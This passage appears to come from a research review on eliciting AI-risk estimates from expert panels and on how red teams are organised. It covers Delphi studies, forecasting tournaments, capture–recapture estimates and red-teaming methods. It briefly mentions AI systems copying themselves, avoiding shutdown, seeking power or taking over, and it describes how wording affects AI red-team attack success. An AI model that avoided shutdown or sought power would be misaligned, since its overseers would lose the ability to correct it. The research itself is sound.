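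The member of Group A who moved from 40% to 55% also seems to have changed their mind sincerely, because their first estimate for the next puzzle was 70%, higher than one colleague's. But people can sincerely change their minds on thin evidence. The colleague with the highest estimate on the fourth puzzle, 60%, had found it very impressive but admitted not understanding every stage of it.

In Group B, the two remaining members ended on the same figure for four of the five puzzles, which may mean they were matching each other's numbers. But their first estimates were never more than three points apart, so any matching made very little difference.

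The published notes include the experts' reasons for their first estimates but not for their revisions, so readers can't tell whether the expert who moved to 55% had heard a new fact or had only noticed that their estimate was the lowest in the group.

The organisers could have collected all the first estimates before any discussion began. Murray and colleagues adopted this order in SaferAI's later methodology, where each expert estimates every parameter alone before the group meets. The nine experts in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* did the same.

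Even with better records, nobody can rerun a workshop with the same people in different groups, because they will remember what they heard the first time. Language models make such reruns possible, and *Scalable Delphi* presents the ability to repeat an elicitation under controlled changes as a feature of AI panels.

### Other scores from before and after a discussion

Records of experts' scores before and after group discussion are rare, partly because suitable experts are hard to find. Participants in the workshop behind *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* pointed to a shortage of people who understand both AI development and a particular field of risk. An organiser who recruits a group of them will usually want their best joint answer, and may have little time for an experiment on how they reach it.

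Some studies collect private ratings and then let discussion replace only some of them. For *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (2025), five of its authors rated how demanding 900 test items were for AI. Three of them independently rated each item. They then met to discuss the items on which the highest and lowest ratings differed by two points or more until they reached a consensus.

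The raters thought the meeting had reduced individual biases and inconsistencies. It may have, but their agreement proves little because the procedure required it. If all three raters had made the same mistake on an item, then under the rule they would never have discussed it at the meeting.

Questions with known answers allow a better test. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, people without specialist knowledge read a debate between two AI systems and then judged which of two statements about a scientific or technological topic was true. In one version, groups of two to four then talked for three to ten minutes with a neutral coordinator. The share who were right was 62.99% before talking and 62.20% afterwards, which fits 80 and then 79 correct answers from 127 people. Everyone in a group had read the same debate and none knew the field, so they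 probably had little to teach each other.

The researchers also calculated how majority votes would have turned out without any discussion. Majority votes improved more than individual judgments, from 43% correct before the debate to 62.5% after it. But they started from a lower level and ended no more accurate than the individuals in the discussion groups. Giving confident people's votes more weight raised the final figure to 65%.

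AI raters also converge. In *Scalable and Personalized Oral Assessments Using Voice AI* (2026), three language models graded oral exams. In one class, all three agreed on 29% of marks before they saw each other's assessments and 74% afterward. In *The Wisdom of Artificial Deliberative Crowds* (2026), models that rated research papers also came closer to human reviewers' verdicts after deliberating.

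The three-round Delphi in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* provides much more data from human experts on AI risk. Of its 272 experts, 214 completed every round. The paper focuses on the final ratings rather than changes between rounds, but its data are public, so other researchers could calculate the changes. They would need to account for the 58 people who did not finish. If the experts with the most unusual views were the most likely to drop out, the ratings would converge without anyone changing their mind. The organisers also pre-filled each expert's earlier answers to save time, which made it easiest to leave them unchanged.

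The experts still disagreed a lot after the third round. When they rated how vulnerable a group was to a risk, they met the study's consensus criteria 81% of the time if the median rating was 5, the highest possible, but only 14% of the time if it was 3. On severity, they disagreed most about how likely the catastrophic outcomes were.

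## Do longer exchanges bring experts on AI closer to each other and to the truth?

At SaferAI's workshop, experts had five minutes to discuss each puzzle. People who disagree about AI may need far longer, because the arguments for and against a catastrophe have many steps and draw on several fields. The Forecasting Research Institute, an American organisation that studies prediction, has twice given people with opposing views weeks or months to persuade each other, but their forecasts hardly changed.

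### Four months of argument

The institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament from June to October 2022, with 80 superforecasters and 89 experts on AI, nuclear war, pandemics and other threats. Everyone first made private forecasts. Superforecasters then worked in teams with other superforecasters, and experts with other experts. Next, the organisers merged the teams so that each contained both groups. Finally, each mixed team read another team's arguments. Participants could revise their forecasts along the way, and the organisers gave prizes for good written reasons.

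Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that neither side materially changed the other's views. Hadshar, writing with the institute, gives the final medians for AI. "Catastrophe" here means that AI kills more than 10% of humanity within five years, and "extinction" means that fewer than 5,000 people remain.

| Forecast | Superforecasters | AI experts |
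|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe by 2030 | 0.01% | 0.35% |
| Catastrophe by 2100 | 2.13% | 12% |
| Extinction by 2030 | 0.0001% | 0.02% |
| Extinction by 2100 | 0.38% | 3% |

The organisers could not pay participants in 2022 for being right about 2100, so for questions beyond 2030 they used reciprocal scoring. Participants gave their own forecasts and were scored on how well they predicted those of the other experts and superforecasters. Those who scored highest tended to put the risks lower. Among the AI experts, the top-scoring fifth had a median of 0.24% for extinction by 2100, compared with 3% for all the AI experts.

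This is weak evidence that the lower figures are right, because that top fifth was five people. And superforecasters scored better than experts only because they were better at predicting other superforecasters' forecasts. Hadshar suggests that they may know each other's thinking, since they belong to a small community that has spent a lot of time discussing forecasts.

Karger and colleagues think the lack of movement would be puzzling if participants had weighed the evidence as perfect reasoners would. They find it less puzzling if people look for evidence that supports what they already believe, and do so more freely when no embarrassing result is likely soon. In support, they point out that the strongest believers in AI risk made extreme forecasts about the distant future but not the near future. These people also overestimated how worried the other participants were.

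Neither observation is decisive. Someone who sincerely expects AI to become dangerous only once it is much more capable would also make ordinary short-range forecasts and extreme long-range ones. The believers misjudged their opponents' opinions, but they could still be right about AI.

### Eight weeks with the best opponents

The participants may never have argued about AI in depth. Scott Alexander suggested in *The Extinction Tournament*, on his blog Astral Codex Ten, that many of them had hardly encountered the case that AI could cause human extinction. They might not have been able to absorb it in a couple of months of discussion, with a dozen other questions to answer. One participant, Peter McCluskey, admitted that in 2022 he had been unprepared to explain why AI was underhyped.

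The institute tested this idea in April and May 2023 through an adversarial collaboration, a project in which opponents work together to find out why they disagree. Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues describe it in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*. They recruited 11 sceptics, nine of them superforecasters, who had put the risk of extinction from AI below 1% in the tournament. They also recruited 11 people who were worried about AI, mostly on the recommendation of staff at Open Philanthropy, the foundation that funded the project, and others in the effective altruism community.

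The participants argued on an online forum. Every two weeks, each also had a video call with someone from the other side, and both tried to summarise the other's view. The sceptics read a series of essays on why this century might be decisive, and most attended question sessions with specialists in AI risk. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median worried participant spent 31.

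The sceptics and the worried group estimated the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. An existential catastrophe meant human extinction, or a collapse lasting at least a million years with fewer than a million people alive or a world economy smaller than $1 trillion a year. The sceptics' median rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the worried group's fell from 25% to 20%.

Most of that movement probably had little to do with the discussions. Six worried participants lowered their forecasts, and three of them said that governments and the public were taking AI more seriously after the release of GPT-4. Another had learned more about how often other species died out after humans arose, one had shifted some probability from catastrophe to a takeover by AI, and one gave no reason. Five sceptics raised their forecasts and four lowered them, not counting one who had made a typing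 error. The sceptics' median rose but their mean fell from 0.54% to 0.46%, so whether they moved towards the worried participants depends on which average is used.

Gaps in percentage points are also a poor measure of persuasion. Suppose a sceptic puts the risk of a catastrophe at 0.1% and a worried expert puts it at 25%. They hear the same news, and both think it is twice as likely if a catastrophe is coming as if it isn't. By Bayes' rule, each should double their odds. The sceptic moves to 0.2% and the worried expert to 40%, so the gap grows from about 25 points to 40, even though they interpreted the news in the same way. If the news had instead halved their odds, they would have moved to 0.05% and 14%, and the gap would have shrunk without either persuading the other.

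News that was a third more likely in a safe world than in a dangerous one would lower a forecast from 25% to 20%. If the sceptics had interpreted the response to GPT-4 as equally strong evidence of safety, their median would have fallen to about 0.075%. It rose instead, so some sceptics may have learned something from their opponents, or they may have reacted to GPT-4 itself. The study can't separate these explanations because it had no comparison group that made the same forecasts over those two months without joining the discussions.

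### What would change their minds?

Rosenberg and colleagues also looked for events that might settle the argument. They and the participants proposed about 250 possible cruxes, which are questions that might change people's forecasts for 2100 and would mostly be answered by 2030. Participants estimated how likely each event was and how high they would consider the risk of catastrophe if that event happened.

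One of the best questions was whether METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, or a similar group would find that AI had developed dangerous abilities such as copying itself and avoiding shutdown. A positive finding would worry the sceptics, while years without one would reassure the worried group a little. But on average, the answer would narrow the gap between a typical pair of opponents only from 22.7 percentage points to 21.5.

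A single crux can rarely have a much larger effect, because people's current forecasts already allow for both answers. Rosenberg and colleagues give the example of a worried participant whose forecast is 25% and who thinks an event has a 20% chance of happening. If the event would lower the forecast to 6.2%, its absence can raise the forecast only to 29.7%, since 0.2 × 6.2% + 0.8 × 29.7% = 25%. The participant therefore thinks the small increase is more likely than the large drop.

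The two groups also mostly cared about different events. The worried group cared about progress in making AI systems do what their developers intend, while the sceptics wanted to see whether lethal technologies developed and whether AI systems sought power in harmful ways. Settling one group's question would often leave the other group's views unchanged.

These differences rested on general views about how the world works. The sceptics started from the observation that the world usually changes slowly, and they distrusted long chains of theoretical argument. The worried group started from the extinction of many large mammals on most continents after humans arrived. Both starting points are reasonable, and a new fact about AI doesn't show which comparison fits AI better.

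The sceptics and the worried group agreed on more than their headline forecasts suggest. Both groups thought it about 90% likely that by 2100 AI would exceed human cognitive performance in more than 95% of economically relevant fields. When Rosenberg and colleagues asked how likely AI was to cause serious harm over the next thousand years, including outcomes such as halving the population or making people miserable, the median answers were 30% for the sceptics and 40% for the worried group. Much of their disagreement was about timing. The median worried participant expected AI to replace humans as the main force shaping the future by 2045, and the median sceptic expected this by 2450.

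The definition of catastrophe accounts for less of the gap. A few survivors on remote islands could prevent extinction, so the researchers also asked how likely AI was to kill more than 60% of humanity within a five-year period before 2100. The medians were still far apart, at 1% and 32%.

The agreement about the next thousand years deserves some caution. Karger and colleagues suspect that people argue more loosely when they don't expect to learn the answer. If so, people may also agree more easily. A sceptic also concedes little by accepting a 30% risk spread over a thousand years.

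### Whose forecasts came true?

The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* (2025) scored some of the tournament's shorter-range forecasts, covering the 38 of 172 questions that events had settled. Both groups had badly underestimated AI, the superforecasters more so. The table gives the average probability each group had assigned to the actual outcomes.

| Outcome | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
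|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH, a mathematics test | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU, a test of general knowledge | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY, a reading test | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

After months of exchanging arguments, both groups' forecasts on these questions were too low. Pooling them would have kept much of that error, as it does whenever a panel's members share a bias. The superforecasters would have done better by moving towards the experts, but even the experts' figures were too low.

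Deferring to experts would have been a mistake on other subjects, such as climate technology. The experts expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 a kilogram in 2024 and the superforecasters expected $4.50, but it cost $7.50. The experts predicted that machines would capture 0.60 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air a year and the superforecasters predicted 0.32 million, but the true figure was 0.01 million. The experts expected faster change than the superforecasters did in both fields, which made them more accurate about AI but less accurate about climate technology.

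Across all 38 questions, superforecasters and experts in their own fields were almost equally accurate. Individuals did not beat a formula that assumed nothing would change, or one that extended the current trend. The median of everyone's forecasts was more accurate than a typical participant by about one standard deviation. It was also slightly more accurate than the no-change formula, but not more accurate than the trend formula.

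These scores compare groups of people, not the forecasts they made before and after talking, so they can't show whether four months of discussion made anyone more accurate. They also don't help to choose between a 0.38% and a 3% risk of extinction, because short-range accuracy had almost no correlation with beliefs about long-range risk. A participant might be good at predicting test scores and still know nothing about whether an advanced AI would act against its developers.

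In 2021 the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, asked computer scientists whether AI could answer each question in the reading and mathematics parts of its test of adult skills. They completed a questionnaire separately and then discussed the results. They largely agreed about reading, where they thought AI could answer roughly 80% of the questions. They were split over mathematics, partly because some imagined a program built for one type of problem and others imagined a single system that could handle every type.

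The discussion was useful because it brought out that difference. Averaging the two sets of ratings would have answered neither question. Most of the experts also expected AI to master both tests within about five years. The 2025 Olympiad result suggests that they were broadly right about mathematics, but an Olympiad doesn't test whether a system can read a price label or a bus timetable, and a result from 2025 can't show who was right about the systems of 2021.

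Experts might learn more from repeated forecasting than from a single long argument. In 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute announced that it would collect predictions of AI progress from a panel of experts over time. Members of such a panel can find out that they were wrong about last year before they predict the next, whereas in the tournament almost all the answers became known after the discussion had ended.

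### Three rounds in writing

In the Delphi study behind *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, some experts used the anonymous comments to answer each other. One complained that other commenters were making a "hand-waving argument" about biased training data, and compared AI to a knife, whose maker isn't to blame for a stabbing. Another wanted companies that rent out computing power to take more responsibility, because they decide which bias-detection tools their customers can get.

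Anonymity lets a junior researcher contradict a famous one without knowing it, but it makes misunderstandings harder to notice. One expert asked the organisers to add a category for people such as loan applicants rejected by a biased system, although the study already had one, called "affected stakeholder". In a meeting, somebody would probably have pointed this out quickly. After three rounds, the experts still disagreed about what it meant for a sector to be vulnerable to the mistreatment of AI systems, and the researchers left those ratings out of their main figures.

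The feedback could introduce a shared error. An example in the supplement shows an AI-generated summary above a list of 12 comments that readers could open. If a summary gives too much space to one argument, everyone who reads only the summary will get the same distorted impression. Publishing the full comments reduces this risk if experts take the time to read them.

The experts agreed most about ratings at the top of the scale, but part of this pattern may come from the scale itself, which stops at 5. Suppose their opinions about one item follow a bell curve centred on 5, with a standard deviation of one point. Anyone who would rate the item higher than 5 has to answer 5, so 69% of the answers are 5 and 93% are 4 or 5. This exceeds the study's consensus thresholds of 60% and 90%. (The supplement gives the lower one as 50%.) If opinions vary just as much but are centred on 3, only 38% of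 answers are 3 and 87% are between 2 and 4, so the item meets neither threshold.

More rounds wouldn't resolve every kind of disagreement either. Better evidence could bring experts closer to the right answer on factual questions, such as whether hospitals are vulnerable to AI errors, but whether a cloud company ought to bear responsibility for what its customers build is largely a question of values. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* makes this distinction and suggests adversarial collaboration for disagreements that a Delphi can't settle. The experience of the 22 people who tried it in 2023 gives little reason to expect that it would settle them either.

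The experts' disagreement about the probability of catastrophe was mostly factual but hard to resolve. For each risk, they spread 100 points over five levels of harm, and many gave similar average severities but differed sharply on the worst level. Their mean probability that dangerous AI capabilities would cause a catastrophe by 2030 was 21.5%. This isn't comparable with the tournament's 0.35%, because a million deaths or $100 billion in losses was enough to count as a catastrophe here, while the tournament required the deaths of about 800 million people. The lower threshold and short horizon should make it possible to check some of these estimates, though a panel would have to judge whether democracy had suffered a "global collapse".

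### Nine experts on cybercrime

SaferAI invited 43 cybersecurity experts to join its study of AI-assisted ransomware, and nine took part. They made estimates, discussed the points on which they differed most, and estimated again. Because so few accepted, the nine may have been unusually interested in AI or unusually convinced that it matters, and discussion among them would not correct for that.

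According to *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, estimates of quantities varied much more than estimates of probabilities. A probability can't exceed 100%, but there is no such limit on the number of criminals who might use AI, how often each would attack, or how much damage each attack would do. A risk model multiplies these quantities. If an expert is typically off by a factor of three on each and the errors are unrelated, the product is typically off by a factor of about seven. If the expert is impressed by AI and overestimates all three by that factor, the product is 27 times too high.

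The experts also disagreed more about AI that could perform harder tasks, much as SaferAI's two groups had in the earlier workshop. These experts had seen criminals use simpler systems, but for more capable ones they had to rely on their own ideas of how attackers work. Which experts took part therefore mattered most for estimates of the most serious risks.

The study compared how far experts' estimates lay from the group's with how uncertain the experts said they were, and found correlations ranging from 0.08 to 0.8. At the high end, experts with unusual estimates usually said they were unsure, while at the low end they were about as confident as the others. Giving less weight to people who say they are unsure would therefore reduce the influence of outliers in some cases and do almost nothing in others. It could also discount an expert whose unusual estimate is right.

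### Have stubborn experts stayed independent?

The tournament's superforecasters and AI experts still gave different answers after months of argument. This may have protected the panel from a cascade, because what each group knew at the start could still affect a pooled forecast.

But people who resist the other side's views may still depend on their own side's. Superforecasters talk to one another, and Open Philanthropy's staff and the wider effective altruism community suggested the people for the worried group. Rosenberg and colleagues found that one of the most informative cruxes for each group was whether its own peers would change their minds about AI. They think people would mostly treat such a change as a sign that new information had emerged. Even so, if everyone in a group waits for the others to change their minds, the group may overlook evidence that any member would have accepted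 alone.

If errors within each group had a correlation of 0.8, its 11 members would be equivalent to about 1.2 independent assessors, and all 22 participants to little more than two. The pooled estimate would depend heavily on how many people the organisers had recruited from each side, and as much on the type of average used. The ordinary mean of 0.12% and 20% is about 10%, but their geometric mean is about 1.5%.

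The less flattering explanation is that the experts ignored good evidence. In 1976 the economist Robert Aumann proved that if two perfect reasoners have the same prior beliefs, and each knows the other's probability, knows that the other knows theirs, and so on, their probabilities must be equal. People whose probabilities still differ by a factor of more than a hundred after eight weeks can't all be reasoners of this kind.

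Aumann's theorem assumes that people start from the same beliefs. The participants didn't, so the theorem doesn't show that they were careless. Someone who starts from the slow pace of history and someone who starts from the extinction of the mammoth can both update correctly on every fact they share and still be far apart. The participants could also summarise each other's arguments well, which suggests that they had listened. It is harder to tell whether people listened in the Delphi study, since an unchanged rating may only be a pre-filled answer that someone was too rushed to revise.

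The forecasts about AI tests give some support to the charge that the superforecasters ignored evidence. After months of contact with people who expected faster progress, they still gave much lower forecasts on all four outcomes. Yet the same reluctance to expect fast progress kept them closer to the truth about hydrogen and carbon capture. The results alone don't justify calling that reluctance stubbornness in one case and good judgment in the other.

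The conditional forecasts from the adversarial collaboration allow a fairer test. Rosenberg and colleagues describe a sceptic who puts the risk of catastrophe at 1%, but would raise that to 3.37% if a certain event happened by 2030 and lower it to 0.41% if it didn't. If the event happens and the sceptic stays at 1%, they have ignored evidence by a standard set in advance, unless other news has lowered their estimate. This can be judged without knowing the true risk.

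## Do red teamers find more failures working apart or together?

Two red teamers can hand in different lists of flaws and both be right, unlike two forecasters who give very different probabilities for the same event. The developer then has more to fix, so the number of distinct failures across all the lists is what matters.

### The discovery curve

Suppose every red teamer has the same chance *p* of finding any given flaw, and one person's success says nothing about another's. All *n* of them miss the flaw with probability (1 − p)^n, so

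share of flaws found = 1 − (1 − p)^n

With p = 0.3, one red teamer finds 30% of the flaws on average, three find 66% and five find 83%. The fifth person adds only 7 points because the other four have already found most of the flaws she finds.

Some real flaws are easier to find than others. Suppose each red teamer has a 55% chance of finding each flaw in the easy half and a 5% chance of finding each flaw in the hard half. One person still finds 30% of the flaws on average, but extra people help much less than they would if all flaws were equally easy to find.

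| Red teamers | All flaws equally hard | Half easy, half hard |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 30% |
| 3 | 66% | 53% |
| 5 | 83% | 60% |
| 10 | 97% | 70% |

Five people will find 98% of the easy flaws but only 23% of the hard ones. A shared approach similarly reduces the number of new flaws each additional person finds. If everyone learned red teaming from the same guide, they will all tend to find the flaws it covers and miss the rest.

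One unusual red teamer can then add more than several typical ones. A sixth red teamer like the first five would raise the share of flaws found from 60% to 63%. An outsider with a 5% chance of finding each easy flaw and a 30% chance of finding each hard one would raise it to 72%, despite finding only about 18% of the flaws alone, fewer than any of the others.

*HoF-Bench* (Simecek, Babayeva and colleagues, 2026) measured a discovery curve for AI models that search computer code for security flaws. Ten small or inexpensive models each examined code containing 95 known flaws four times, without communicating. On average, one pass found 68% of the flaws that the same model found in four. Four passes found about 53% of all the flaws, so one pass found roughly 36%. If every flaw had been equally hard to find, four passes would have found about 83%. When the models also had a briefing on what the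 code did, every model found the same 21 flaws, and no model found 11 others.

Mixing models helped a little. Four passes by the strongest model found 65 flaws, while one pass each by that model and the next three best found 68 on average. Twelve passes split among three cheap models found 70 and cost about half as much as the strongest model's four passes.

The security firm that ran the study had found all 95 flaws with its own AI system, so the set includes only flaws that AI can find. The researchers also told the models which files to examine. Without that help, the models would probably have found a smaller share.

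### Separate searchers in usability testing

Nielsen and Molich (1990) measured a similar curve for human searchers in *Heuristic Evaluation of User Interfaces*. They gave people the design of a computer or telephone service and asked each person to report everything about it that would trouble a user. They ran four experiments with 34 to 77 people in each, mostly computer science students and computing professionals. The average person found 51% of the known problems in the first experiment, and 38%, 26% and 20% in the others.

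Nielsen and Molich then drew thousands of random sets of reports and counted the distinct problems in each set. Five people together found about two thirds of the problems. The formula would give an average of about 83% if all the problems within each service had been equally hard to spot, but their difficulty varied. While 95% of people noticed that one service erased the telephone number they had just typed, only 12% noticed that another sorted bus information by the company's departments instead of by bus number.

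People who found few problems overall sometimes found hard ones that better searchers had missed. How well people did at finding problems in one telephone service was also only weakly related to how well they did with a similar one (R² = 0.33). An organiser would therefore struggle to pick the best searcher in advance, which is a good reason to use several.

Nielsen and Molich recommended that people write their reports separately before comparing them, because people who start out together may steer each other towards the same approach. Their reasoning is plausible, but they could not test it because nobody in their experiments worked in a group.

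### Thinking of ideas together and apart

Psychologists have compared people working in groups with people working apart in experiments on brainstorming. In the 1950s Alex Osborn, an advertising executive, claimed that an average person can think of twice as many ideas in a group as alone. To test this, researchers compare a group that talks with a nominal group of people who work apart. They pool the nominal group's ideas afterwards and count duplicates only once.

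*Productivity Loss In Brainstorming Groups* (Diehl and Stroebe, 1987) lists 22 experiments that compared people brainstorming together with the same number of people working alone. In 18 of them, the people working alone produced more ideas in total. The other four, which all used pairs, found no difference.

People in a group might leave the work to others or worry about looking foolish. They might also lose ideas while they wait for a turn to speak, which psychologists call production blocking. To isolate the effect of waiting, Diehl and Stroebe had 60 students, in sets of four, spend 15 minutes suggesting ways to reduce unemployment in Germany. Some sat in separate rooms and had to stay silent while lights showed that another member was speaking.

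| Arrangement | Distinct ideas per four people |
|---|---|
| Talking in a group | 56 |
| Separate rooms, taking turns, hearing each other | 38 |
| Separate rooms, taking turns, not hearing each other | 46 |
| Separate rooms, free to speak at any time | 103 |
| Working alone | 106 |

Having to wait to speak cut the number of ideas by more than half, even when the students could not hear one another. Each arrangement had only three sets of students, but the gap is too large to be due to chance. The groups weren't short of time, since they talked for only 73% of their session. Diehl and Stroebe suggested that people can hold only a few ideas in mind, so they stop developing new ones while they wait to voice the ones they have.

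Fear of judgment also reduced the number of ideas, at least among people working alone. In another of their experiments, students produced about 47 ideas per topic when they expected no evaluation and about 26 when they believed that judges or fellow students would assess them. A developer that watches its red-teaming sessions live might discourage odd attempts in the same way. But this fear did not explain the gap between groups and people working separately.

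A later meta-analysis, *Productivity Loss in Brainstorming Groups* (Mullen, Johnson and Salas, 1991), confirmed that talking groups generally produce fewer and worse ideas than nominal groups, and that the loss is greater in larger groups.

These results apply to some red teams much more than to others. Five people sharing one keyboard have to take turns, and will probably try far fewer things than five people working alone. But if each of them has a keyboard, nobody has to wait, even if they sit in the same room and talk. Brainstorming experiments also count ideas whether or not they would work, while a red teamer has to make the system fail. A colleague's advice could make more attempts succeed, even though it might not lead to more attempts.

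### Do inspection meetings find anything new?

Software inspection is a closer comparison, because reviewers look for real faults in a document or program. Traditionally, they read it alone first and then meet to go through it together. *An Experiment to Assess Cost-Benefits of Inspection Meetings and their Alternatives*, by McCarthy, Porter and colleagues, describes two studies at AT&T with different results on the value of the meeting. Lawrence Votta studied 20 inspections of software designs and found that about 5% of the faults were first found at the meeting. The other study covered more than 100 code inspections, and the average was 33%. Reviewers found nothing new at many of those meetings, but at some they found as many as 80% of the faults.

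Looking for reasons, McCarthy and colleagues found that some reviewers looked for faults while reading alone, but others only got to know the code and waited until the meeting to look for faults. Meetings will seem productive when people have put off their searching until then. In the 40% of code inspections for which the researchers had notes, only 30% of the faults first found at meetings came out of a visible discussion. Reviewers may have found many of the others just by looking at the code a second time.

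A fair test therefore compares a meeting with a second reading done alone. Porter and colleagues ran this test with 21 graduate students in 1995 and 27 professional developers in 1996. The second reading turned up more new faults than a meeting did, so the teams that read twice and never met found more faults in total.

Johnson and Tjahjono (1998), in *Does Every Inspection Really Need a Meeting?*, ran an independent experiment with 24 groups of three. Meetings took more effort and did not find significantly more defects, but they did filter out more false positives (reported defects that were not real), and participants preferred them. Porter and Johnson reanalysed both experiments within a common framework in *Assessing Software Review Meetings* and found many striking similarities between the results.

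Some faults can also go unreported at meetings. In an earlier experiment, students never mentioned some of the faults they had found while reading alone, and these losses cancelled out the new faults found at the meeting. An organiser can avoid this by collecting everyone's written list before they meet.

Who does the red teaming may matter more than whether they meet or work alone. In one set of software inspections, the code and the people who reviewed it accounted for about half of the variation in how well the inspections worked, while the structure of the process accounted for about 3%.

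The inspection studies suggest that meetings help red teamers more with checking findings than with making them. For example, a colleague from the right field can quickly point out that a chatbot's alarming answer is harmless nonsense. Rating how harmful a real finding is would be a separate task.

### Estimating what everyone missed

If red teamers work apart, the overlap between their lists of flaws can show roughly how many they all missed. The method, called capture–recapture, comes from biology. To estimate the number of fish in a lake, a biologist catches some, marks them, releases them and later catches a second sample. If a tenth of the second sample carry marks, the first sample was probably about a tenth of all the fish. Researchers introduced the method to software inspection in 1992, according to *Capture-recapture in software inspections after 10 years research* (2004).

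Suppose Ana finds 12 flaws and Ben finds 10, and 6 of these are on both lists. Ben found half of Ana's flaws. If he was equally good at finding the flaws she missed, his 10 are half of the total, which must be about 20. In general,

estimated total = (Ana's flaws × Ben's flaws) / flaws on both lists

Between them they found 16 distinct flaws out of an estimated 20, so about four remain. If their lists had shared only three flaws, they would have found 19 out of an estimated 40, leaving about 21. A small overlap means that they duplicated little work, but also that many flaws are still to be found.

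The estimate is too low if some flaws are hard for everyone to find. Suppose a system has 40 flaws, half easy and half hard, with the same chances as before. Ana and Ben each find 12 on average, with about 6 in common, so the formula gives a total of about 24. They have found 18 distinct flaws and will expect about six more, but 22 remain. Nearly all the flaws they found were easy, so the overlap between their lists is almost no help in estimating the number of hard ones.

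The estimate will also be off if Ana tells Ben where to look, because their lists will overlap more and the system will seem better searched than it is. If the organiser gives them different parts of the system to test, their lists may not overlap at all, in which case the formula can't give an answer.

*Quantitative evaluation of capture-recapture models to control software inspections* found that no version of the method was accurate enough with fewer than four inspectors, and that the estimates were substantially too low. A low estimate is therefore a poor reason to stop searching, though a high one is a good reason to continue. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* warns more generally that finding no risks does not mean the risks are low, because red teams often miss flaws, particularly when they have limited access or resources.

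Capture–recapture would be harder to apply to a chatbot than to a computer program, because it is harder to decide when two findings are the same. Simecek and colleagues counted two findings as the same only if they matched in the part of the code at fault, the underlying cause, the conditions for an attack and its effect. A chatbot's harmful answer rarely has an identifiable cause. If two red teamers get similar answers with different questions, one organiser might count a single flaw and another might count two. The second organiser would see less overlap and conclude that more flaws remain.

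### How AI developers organise their red teams

OpenAI chooses its outside red teamers to fit the system. According to Ahmad and colleagues, OpenAI gave priority to the natural sciences, cybersecurity and the model's ability to act autonomously for GPT-4, but was more concerned with misinformation and bias for the image generator DALL-E 3. OpenAI's staff usually choose the first areas to test, and the red teamers then narrow or widen them. Each red teamer documents their own findings, usually in a set format.

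OpenAI recruited 41 outside experts to test GPT-4, according to the Frontier Model Forum's *What is Red Teaming?*, a collection of case studies from an industry body of AI developers. The experts came mainly from 13 fields, including chemistry, law, education and nuclear risk. If OpenAI spread them evenly, there were about three per field. Three people who each have a 30% chance of finding any given flaw would find about two thirds of the flaws in their field, or fewer if some flaws are hard for all of them. Recruiting from many fields limits duplicate findings, but capture–recapture would not be reliable with so few people in each field.

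Microsoft's early work on the same model was more collective. In late 2022 it brought together more than 20 of its own experts in law, policy, security and other areas to explore GPT-4 without any added safeguards. More than 50 then tested the Bing chatbot in weekly sprints, in which they tested the highest-priority features and risks, documented the results and worked with the teams responsible for safeguards. They started with a list of risks from the first exercise but still found new ones, which led them to change their priorities. This suggests that repeated rounds are useful, but it doesn't show whether the experts would have found more by working apart.

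Public competitions can recruit far more red teamers than a developer could hire. *Reality Check* (2025) presents public red teaming as a complement to expert testing because it widens the range of risks tested. An organiser could discourage duplicates by paying only for the first report of each flaw, but should still keep the later reports because capture–recapture estimates depend on them.

Developers also use software to search for failures on a larger scale. *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (2025) explains that Microsoft's red team turned to automation because the company was releasing too many AI products to test by hand. But more attempts don't always find more distinct failures. OpenAI's *Advancing red teaming with people and AI* (2024) reported that automated red teamers often repeated known strategies or produced new ones that didn't work. OpenAI responded by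 training a red-teaming model with rewards for differing from its past attempts.

Red teamers who never speak to each other may still search in the same places because they have the same instructions. Feffer, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions*, tested how much the wording matters. They took the instructions from five real exercises with human red teamers, rewrote them in 45 ways and gave each version to the same AI attacker, which made 22,500 attempts on five models. Instructions that named either a broad type of harm or one very specific harm led to more successful attacks than moderately specific ones. More attacks succeeded when the instructions included examples of harm, and fewer when they included definitions of harm.

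Feffer and colleagues measured the share of attacks that succeeded, not the number of distinct failures. Showing red teamers an example might raise the success rate by leading them all to the same few flaws. An organiser could reduce this risk by giving different red teamers different instructions.

A group of testers may include no one who can find a particular flaw. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (2025) reports that most testing is limited to English. If a failure occurs only in Swahili, testers who speak only English have no chance of finding it, however many take part. Adding one Swahili speaker would help more than another hundred English-only testers.

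Software might imitate some of this variety. In *PersonaTeaming* (2026), 11 industry practitioners invented characters with different backgrounds and used AI suggestions to write tests from the characters' points of view. The practitioners said the suggestions encouraged unusual thinking even when they didn't follow them closely. However, an invented character can't supply knowledge that neither the practitioner nor the AI has.

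### Failures that one person can't reach alone

The evidence so far mostly favours searching separately, but nearly all of it concerns things that one person can find alone. *Reality Check* points out that some of an AI system's vulnerabilities may appear only after several interactions. If those interactions require different skills, a team has a clear advantage.

Suppose finding a failure takes two steps, one requiring knowledge of chemistry and the other knowledge of computer security. A chemist has a 50% chance of completing the first step and a 5% chance of completing the second. A security specialist's chances are reversed. Alone, each has a 2.5% chance of completing both, so the chance that at least one of them finds the failure is about 5%. If they work together and either can complete each step, they have a 52.5% chance of completing a given step (1 − 0.5 × 0.95) and about a 28%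 chance of completing both.

This advantage depends on passing on half-finished work, which people can do without meeting. The chemist could write down how far she got and leave the rest to a colleague. But an organiser who asks only for successful attacks won't see her notes. Red teamers who work separately should therefore record promising attempts that didn't work, as well as the failures they have confirmed in the system.

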